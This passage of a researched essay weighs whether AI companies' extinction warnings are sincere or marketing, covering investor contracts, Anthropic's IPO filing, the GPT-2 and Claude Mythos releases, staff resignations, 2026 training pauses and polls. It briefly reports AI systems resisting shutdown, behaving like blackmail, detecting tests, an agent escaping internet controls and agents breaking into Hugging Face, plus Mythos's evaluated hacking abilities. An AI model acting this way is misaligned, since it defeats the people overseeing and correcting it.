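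This explanation of the warnings has two problems. First, B's value comes from the claim that its machine can do any job, and the warning matters only if investors take it as evidence for that claim. Meta promises superintelligence with very little alarm. Second, professional investors seem to discount such numbers heavily. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that they would treat the $30 trillion as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts and products, though small investors might take it literally. Anthropic reportedly hopes for nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1 per cent of $30 trillion. The newsletter writer Fred Hickey called the $30 trillion figure "nonsense" and noted that the whole United States produces about $32.5 trillion a year.

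Companies have inflated their market estimates before without frightening people. In 2019, Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by counting every mile that people travel by private car or public transport.

### Admitting a fault

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that studies going back to the 1940s show people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses in their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. She thinks Altman has understood this since his twenties, when he told a reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product.

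The best-known early study comes from the US Army. In 1945, the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield wanted to convince soldiers that the war against Japan would last long after Germany's defeat. Some soldiers heard a radio talk that gave only reasons to expect a long war. Others heard the same talk with some reasons to expect a short one added. On average the two talks worked about equally well. The two-sided talk worked better on men who had initially disagreed and on those who had finished high school, while the one-sided talk worked better on men who already agreed and on those with less schooling. The psychologists published these results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949).

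Later research suggests that the tactic is harder to use successfully. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled the studies in 1999 and found that raising an objection and answering it makes a message more persuasive, but raising one without answering it usually makes the message slightly less persuasive than not mentioning it. Advertisements were a partial exception, since an unanswered admission made the advertiser more believable but did not make the advertisement more persuasive.

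By this standard, an executive who says only that AI might destroy humanity is making a poor sales pitch. Anthropic usually answers this worry by saying that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people should do it. But the soldiers heard real arguments against the speaker's position, and sceptical listeners may notice that "our product may be too powerful" is a much more flattering confession than "our product makes things up".

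### Free coverage

In her column, Olson also describes how alarm attracts attention. In 2019 OpenAI said that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model, and by her account the only result was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building. In April 2026 Anthropic announced, with what Olson calls a slick video, that its new Mythos model could find unknown security flaws in widely used software. It gave access only to selected companies such as Apple and Amazon. Olson found the company's evidence unsettling, but said it was hard for an outsider to tell how much of the warning was exaggerated.

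Critics sometimes assume, without showing it, that the attention companies get from warnings leads to sales. QOSHE's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), a repost of an article from that May, complains that companies like Anthropic issue warnings "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars". That order of events is right, but Anthropic's sales were also growing extremely fast that spring, and investors would probably have noticed this without any warnings.

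Most manufacturers would not want this kind of publicity. Cal Newport's open letter *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford releasing a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and explaining that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport finds the AI companies' messages just as absurd. But catching fire does not make a truck better at carrying timber, whereas a program that can break into a bank's computers is probably also good at protecting them, so warnings about what AI can do make the product look good. Warnings that AI is unreliable or disobedient are much more like Ford's.

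### A mission that attracts staff

In 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that they start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought that AI was almost certainly unstoppable and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first, and he guessed that they could get many of the top fifty or so researchers to join. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a protest against OpenAI's restructuring plans, reproduces the message. Anthropic recruited in a similar way. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI hoping to develop AI more safely.

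Companies offer recruits financial rewards as well as a mission. When OpenAI (2019) announced that it would create a for-profit company, it warned of machines pursuing the wrong goals and of an economy running out of control, and ended with "we're hiring :)!". It also said it needed the new company partly so that it could give employees shares, as start-ups do. But people who join because they believe the warnings may leave and repeat them, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026.

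Some of Anthropic's staff seem to want more than money. According to thezvi, employees hold a special class of shares that gives them votes on certain matters but no right to profits, and the company allots these shares almost entirely based on how much stock each person has pledged to charity.

### What OpenAI told its investors

Contracts are more expensive to get wrong than speeches, so they are better evidence of what a company expects. OpenAI's 2019 terms limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could never receive more than $1 billion. Everything above the cap belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if the company became almost unimaginably valuable, and OpenAI said that if it succeeded it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them. thezvi's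 *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone could ever reach from here, and that this would not be all right for one group to own.

OpenAI also told investors to think of their money as a donation. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the for-profit's operating agreement, which explained that nobody could be sure what money would be for once AGI existed. The company repeated the warning on its website. *Investments are donations*, from the German technology news site heise, pointed out that OpenAI was warning investors they might lose their money because the company had succeeded, not because it had failed.

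This passage is the critics' strongest evidence because it lets a start-up boast extravagantly while appearing to discourage investment. But investors also signed agreements that put the mission ahead of some or all of their financial stake, a real restriction that a company could have left out if it only wanted to look impressive.

OpenAI gave up these terms when it needed much more money. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published that May, Altman wrote that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be", but announced that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He said that the profit cap had made sense when one company might have dominated AGI, and that OpenAI now needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. According to OpenAI's *Our structure* page, all its shareholders have owned ordinary stock since October 2025. The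 page no longer includes the donation warning. OpenAI seems to have found that offering unlimited profits was a better way to raise money than talking about the end of money.

### The AGI clause

For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, also had a clause about superhuman AI. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the earlier arrangement, OpenAI's board decided when that had happened, which gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason never to agree.

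*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. A court would have struggled to apply the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more measurable definition, under which AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any announcement of AGI. In February 2026, they said that the definition and the process had not changed.

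Two months later the clause was gone. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the wording that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

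When lawyers became involved, the companies replaced AGI with a sum of money. Lawyers would probably have wanted a number even if both sides had been sincere, so the change doesn't prove that AGI was only a slogan. The clause does show that the idea was commercially awkward. OpenAI could use AGI to inspire the public, but neither company could plan a business around an event that one of them might announce at any time.

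### Anthropic's listing papers

In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* mentioned that Anthropic's prospectus listed existential risk to humanity, while other reports said that the company had made no prospectus public. Both were right, because Anthropic had sent a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June and Reuters had seen an unpublished version, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* explains.

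Anthropic's IPO filing, published on 26 October, warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Risk disclosures took up 93 of its 335 pages. They took up 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which also develops AI and went public in June, according to an Associated Press story in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

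American law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and lawyers tend to list everything because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. The length of these disclosures therefore proves little, but many of the risks are ones a company like Ford would be embarrassed to disclose about its products. Anthropic wrote that its models might resist being shut down or behave in ways resembling blackmail, and that they may detect when they are being tested, which limits how well the company can judge their safety. It also wrote that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

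The founders' letter in the same filing is closer to what the critics describe. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," they wrote, "and anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." Because the letter attributes the danger to the technology's power, a reader can hardly accept the danger without accepting the power. The Associated Press remarked that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

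thezvi read the whole document closely and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats making AI do what people want as a fairly ordinary problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He believes that AI could kill everyone, so he is quick to notice when a company plays this down. Still, if fear were the best way to sell shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to put more of it in the document it uses to sell them.

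### What the advertisements leave out

Companies control every word of their advertisements, which rarely mention catastrophe. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organising book clubs, writing children's fan letters and helping with eulogies. Some companies would presumably use fear of extinction in their commercials if they thought it sold subscriptions.

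Serazio does not see this as a problem for his argument, because he thinks people must both believe the technology is powerful and feel comfortable letting it into their lives. In his view, the warnings achieve the first and the commercials the second. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to disprove, since frightening and soothing messages both count in its favour. It is more convincing to claim only that talk of danger may impress investors, governments and job applicants, who care about how far the technology could go, but not someone who wants help with a eulogy.

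The warnings could be a handicap even among investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to mark the stock down. Amodei also answered the charge directly in late 2025, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He said that people could already verify some of his claims and that others would depend on the future. "We're not always gonna be right," he said, "but we're calling it as best we can."

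### What share prices did

Share prices are an imperfect test of what companies gain, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave the loudest warnings of September 2026, were not publicly traded at the time. The closest evidence came in November, when Anthropic listed. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, wrote that the rise in AI shares had slowed in recent weeks, and attributed this to heavy spending, weaker demand and investors who wanted returns, not to the warnings.

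In early October, bankers had discussed valuing Anthropic at about $2 trillion. The company sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including stock promised to employees (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). That price was above the $70 to $78 it had asked for eight days earlier. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the sale price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

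Months of warnings evidently did not scare buyers away. Nobody can tell from these prices whether the warnings attracted them, because Anthropic's revenue also rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026. Investors could want shares because of that growth without believing in a "country of geniuses", but they may have needed a similar belief to be comfortable with the $895 billion that the company has promised to spend, nearly all of it on computing.

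On the day of the listing, Amodei publicly pledged that Anthropic would slow the training and release of its systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Executives rarely tell new shareholders that the next product may be late. But thezvi had read the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators in. The new shareholders cannot decide whether it slows down, because the founders control 50.1 per cent of the ordinary vote.

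## Do the companies believe their own warnings?

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to slow down, and it will be some time before anyone knows whether he meant it. Most of the industry's warnings are like that promise in that they require little sacrifice. The evidence for whether executives believe them has to come from when the executives started giving warnings, who agrees with them, and what they have given up as a result.

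### What to look for

If the executives are sincere, we would expect them to have started warning people before there was much money in AI. We would also expect people who know the technology but have nothing to sell to share at least some of their worries, and the companies to sometimes do things that hurt their own interests, such as delaying a product.

If the warnings are marketing, they should cluster around launches and fund-raising, make the product sound powerful, and do the company no harm.

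The timing of a company's warnings is weaker evidence about its sincerity than it appears. A laboratory learns what a new model can do shortly before launching it, so even an honest company would give many of its warnings at launches. Altman's 2015 blog posts came only months before OpenAI was founded. What a company gives up because of its warnings is better evidence. A fishmonger who says his oysters may be bad gives customers little reason to think he believes it unless he throws them away.

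A frightened researcher, a calculating chief executive and a press officer with no opinion can all work on the same announcement, so the answer may differ from person to person within a company.

AI companies have occasionally said that a new model was too risky for general release. OpenAI did so in 2019 and Anthropic did in 2026, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark were involved both times.

### GPT-2

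On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program it had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening, GPT-2 could write a page of fairly coherent prose to follow it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not release the trained model because people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead.

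Nobody at OpenAI claimed that GPT-2 was superhuman. The staff wrote that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and that the program sometimes described fires burning under water. They called their decision to withhold the full model "an experiment" and said they were not sure it was right. The widely remembered phrase "too dangerous to release" is not in the announcement. It comes from the press coverage, according to *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI.

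Critics complained at once. EFF, an American digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, but faulted it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others accused the company of seeking hype. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written by a former OpenAI intern, discussed that accusation. The former intern also described being "pretty shocked" by the program's story about English-speaking unicorns, having searched an earlier system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. People who had worked on such systems could evidently find GPT-2 alarming without being swayed by marketing.

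OpenAI then released the model in stages, as described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The first version, in February, had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the larger versions. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI said this small difference made it more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacism, jihadism and other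 causes.

OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored public forums where people discussed misusing GPT-2. They found that most of these people understood little about machine learning and that the discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the original announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning had probably given some people the idea of misusing the model.

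Others soon had similar technology despite OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich, Connor Leahy, built his own version but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. Larger models from other developers were already available when OpenAI released the full GPT-2, so the model was probably less dangerous than the company had feared. It's harder to say how much the delay helped, since nobody knows what people would have done with the full model if OpenAI had released it in February.

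The episode is also weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and gave up little by holding it back. Less than a month after the announcement, OpenAI created its for-profit company and started looking for investors, which fits the marketing explanation. But a company that only wanted attention had no need to publish a long report showing that the misuse it feared had barely happened.

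*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later, but it doesn't always work. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, and somebody leaked the model 12 days after the company first let people use it online.

### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, Amodei and Clark were running Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic said it would not make Mythos generally available because of the model's "large increase in capabilities." The company was mainly worried about hacking, and said Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about.

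Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie criticized Anthropic's announcement as a highlight reel. Anthropic presented a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with two by its previous best model. But it did not say how often Mythos reported a flaw that wasn't there.

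That number matters a great deal because two companies could each truthfully advertise that their program found 90 real flaws, even if one program reported 100 flaws in total and the other reported 10,000. The first program would save its users a lot of work, and the second would waste months of their time.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticised Anthropic's claim that the model had found "thousands" of flaws. Anthropic had extrapolated from only 198 reports that contractors checked by hand, and the contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90 per cent of them. Mythos had also failed to exploit any of the flaws it found in the core of the Linux operating system. According to Planet Earth and Beyond's sceptical blog post *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, Heidy Khlaaf of the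 AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wondered whether the vague language was meant to attract investment without much scrutiny.

In 2019 the public mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what GPT-2 could do. For Mythos, the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute gave Mythos exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

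The institute also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed in a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching that equipment. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

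The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no human defenders and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but that nobody could say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

In June, the research institute Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The report combined about fifteen tests, most of which involved exploiting known flaws, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with an error range of three to thirteen months.

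The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Companies in the project reported far more of them than usual, but they also spent far more money looking. Earlier AI tools had already searched the code of curl, a widely used program for moving data across the internet. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the older tools. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

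In May, Anthropic published some of the missing numbers. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. Anthropic said that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were as serious as Mythos had claimed. The first figure is a fairly good answer to the critics. The second is well below the 90 per cent agreement on severity that Anthropic had advertised in April, though the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

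In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier still called the project "a fantastic PR move", noted that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. The security company VulnCheck calculated that five months into the project, only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic explained that humans have to check each finding first, which is slow.

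So most of Anthropic's claim about the danger held up. It is harder to judge whether the company made a sacrifice. It gave up roughly two months of public sales. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were now "robust enough", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. This followed the plan Anthropic had set out in April. Willison, who had quoted that plan at the time, thought the security risks were credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

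The blogger at Planet Earth and Beyond cited a leaked memo in which OpenAI claimed that Anthropic was short of computing power. OpenAI is a rival and not a neutral source. If it was right, Anthropic would have struggled to serve the whole public anyway, so it gave up much less by keeping Mythos for large customers. OpenAI also announced within days that its own new security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was too dangerous for the public. Two laboratories with similar models could honestly reach the same conclusion in the same fortnight, but the timing looks like competition.

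| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger the company named | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Hacking through unknown software flaws |
| Who could use it first | Four research groups | About 50 organisations that build or run important software |
| Wait for general release | Nine months | Two months, for a similar model with safeguards |
| Outside evidence | Readers found its text fairly credible; OpenAI saw little misuse | Finished a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
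| What the company gave up | Very little, since it was not selling the model | Two months of public sales, perhaps fewer than it seems |

Despite their many complaints about the missing data, Schneier and Lie called the decision to hold Mythos back "evidence of seriousness". That seems fair, because Anthropic could have advertised the same abilities and sold the model to everyone on the same day.

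### Warnings from people with less to sell

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible. He resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and he thinks there is a significant risk that it will cause human extinction. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause and, two months later, the one-sentence statement on extinction.

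Neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio needs to sell an AI model. They do have reputations, and a warning that AI might kill everybody also makes its inventors look important. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks they are wrong, so their prizes can't settle whether the danger is real. But their example makes it easier to believe that the executives are sincere, since well-informed people can evidently reach the same view without owning a company that profits from it.

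Employees know more than outsiders about what their colleagues believe. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher in his twenties who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was quitting. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Philip Ball reported in Prospect. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," in a passage that Serazio quotes.

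Saying so cost Coxon money. Companies like Anthropic promise employees shares but let them keep the shares only if they stay long enough, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon left before his had vested. Anthropic was already preparing to sell its stock to the public, so an employee who thought the warnings were a sales technique would have had a strong financial reason to stay longer.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems do what people want. He backed Coxon up and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" when asked about it on the BBC's *Newsnight* the day after Coxon's post.

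Jones (2026) complained in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that Coxon had said little about how the extinction would happen and had offered no evidence, and that journalists repeated Hubinger's number without asking where it came from. Ball made a similar complaint about the assumption that the people who build AI must know best. Both are good objections to these claims as evidence of how dangerous AI is, but they matter much less to whether Anthropic's staff believe what the company says, because even a number with no calculation behind it is quite good evidence of what the person giving it believes.

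Coxon's resignation is also limited evidence, because he was one person and the public does not hear from employees who think the danger is exaggerated. He said that his colleagues believed in the danger and were building the technology anyway. If he is right, the companies are reckless as well as sincere.

### The pauses of 2026

A training pause costs a company money because it delays the work of its researchers and expensive computers while rivals continue. OpenAI paused more than once in 2026. In August it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

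In September an OpenAI agent in training got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) quoted the company's promise to pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with tools. OpenAI then gave up a product launch, its biggest sacrifice. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

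Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale. In August 2026, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

These pauses are strong evidence that OpenAI worries about its current systems, but weaker evidence that it believes its statements about superintelligence. A firm that was only pretending to worry, as a way to advertise its product's power, would have released the product. But OpenAI had reasons to pause even if nobody there fears extinction. Its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and politicians had started asking questions. Any manufacturer would want to stop and look for the fault. A program that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product for ordinary business reasons, because a bank that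 buys one could lose its records.

### Racing anyway

The most obvious evidence that the companies don't believe their own warnings is that they keep building AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that when executives describe how powerful the next models might become, the natural response is to ask why they are racing to build them. People who hear such warnings from companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars tend to suspect hypocrisy or fear-based marketing.

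Axios also offered a partial explanation for the gap between insiders and everyone else. The big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training results months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders can't see. That is plausible, and the British tests of Mythos suggest it was true at least once. But it also means the public has to trust warnings it cannot check.

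The companies' usual answer, that somebody else would build the technology if they stopped, can be sincere. An executive might think the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if her rivals build superintelligence without her, and 8 per cent if her more careful company stays ahead. She could then believe both that her product might end the world and that she should work on it as fast as she can.

Her problem is that the 8 per cent is her own estimate, and she gets very rich if it is lower than 10. If her rivals all make the same calculation about themselves, everybody speeds up and both percentages may rise. An executive who didn't believe the warnings would certainly race, while only some of those who believed them would. Racing is therefore evidence against sincerity, but weaker evidence than critics suppose.

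Anthropic's own rules are more awkward for the company. It used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the rules in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

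A promise to stop is easy to keep until a company nears the point where it would have to stop. Anthropic withdrew its promise six weeks before it announced a model that it considered too risky to release to the public, which is what a critic would have predicted. Anthropic can reply, as it usually does, that stopping would hand the lead to careless rivals, but that was just as true when it made the promise. The most charitable reading is that Anthropic expected other companies to make similar commitments and changed its mind when they didn't.

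The company deserves credit for changing the rule in public instead of breaking it quietly. But investors and governments should remember that change when they consider Amodei's November promise to slow down for as long as necessary, because the promise has no more legal force than the old rule did.

### Believing what pays

Many critics write as though the executives must be either honest or lying. Mint's *AI doomsaying*, an opinion piece from September 2026, asks whether they "genuinely mean it" when they beg governments to restrain them, and suggests that their real audience is prospective investors. It reasonably notes that stories about conspiring AI agents get far more attention than good news. It is less convincing when it claims that nobody writes about the lethal potential of older inventions such as atomic energy, because people have written extensively about the dangers of nuclear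 weapons since 1945.

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun both dismissed the alarm over Mythos, but they accused Anthropic of different things. Marcus said, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played", which implies deliberate deception. LeCun called it "BS from self-delusion", meaning that Anthropic's people had first fooled themselves. Planet Earth and Beyond quoted the two remarks side by side as if the men agreed.

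Ball sides with LeCun. He argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, so successfully that the men "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

AI companies are full of people who sincerely believe the warnings, but ten years of funding and hiring would have produced this whether or not the danger was real. The people who started AI companies in the 2010s mostly already thought AI would be enormously important. Investors gave the most money to the founders who argued this most persuasively, and it is easier to be persuasive about something you believe. The founders then recruited staff by telling them the work would decide the future of humanity, which attracted people who already suspected as much.

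Self-persuasion is hard to test from outside, because someone who has talked himself into a false belief behaves much like someone with a true one. The best clue is probably how he treats evidence that he was wrong. By that test, the companies have done better than LeCun's phrase suggests. OpenAI reported in 2019 that it had found hardly any of the misuse it had warned about, and then released GPT-2 in full. Anthropic published the figure showing that Mythos often overrated the flaws it found. Neither company has yet had to report evidence against the larger belief, that superhuman machines are coming and might escape control, and it is hard to imagine what such evidence would look like before the machines arrive.

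Serazio argues that a true warning can double as advertising, and he counts Coxon's own hand-wringing as part of the sales pitch. This explains Coxon better than cruder versions of the marketing theory, which don't easily explain why he gave up his shares. But it also weakens an argument that critics often use, because if a sincere warning can help sell AI, then its value as advertising is not evidence of whether the person giving it means it.

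## Does this talk make the public more afraid?

Most Americans do not share the critics' suspicion that the warnings are a sales pitch. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 poll for the news site Politico, only 26 per cent said AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. About half thought the leaders sincerely believed their warnings, according to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, an article on the same poll in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. But people can believe an executive is sincere and still think he is wrong, and some of those who agree with him were probably worried before he spoke.

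### What Americans said in autumn 2026

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Seventeen per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of it, 26 per cent saw a moderate risk, and 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. Headlines about a terrified majority come from adding the first three groups to get 63 per cent, but "terrified" is a strong word for people who saw a moderate risk. Seventy per cent of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump voters.

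A Quinnipiac University poll later that month produced an even higher figure. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38 per cent who were very concerned. The pollsters questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

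Much of the difference between such polls comes from their wording, which can make the same person count as worried in one and unworried in another. A woman who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that AI will wipe out humanity could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, since almost anything "could potentially" happen. She might answer "moderate" or "very small" to Public First. If a pollster asked whether extinction was likely, she would have to say no. The political magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about that between 29 May and 3 June, and only 27 per cent said extinction from AI was likely, as Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

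Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted to continue, and the rest didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options: 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many people who would choose a pause over carrying on probably prefer slowing down to either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. Most of its respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

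An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked about pace and priorities instead of extinction. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota who was interviewed said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator*. Many people probably have both worries, so a poll that asks about only one will miss the other.

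### Afraid of whom?

Quinnipiac also asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing it on their own. Fifty-two per cent chose people and 33 per cent chose the agents. By contrast, the creator framing presents the machine as the main danger and its makers as struggling to control it.

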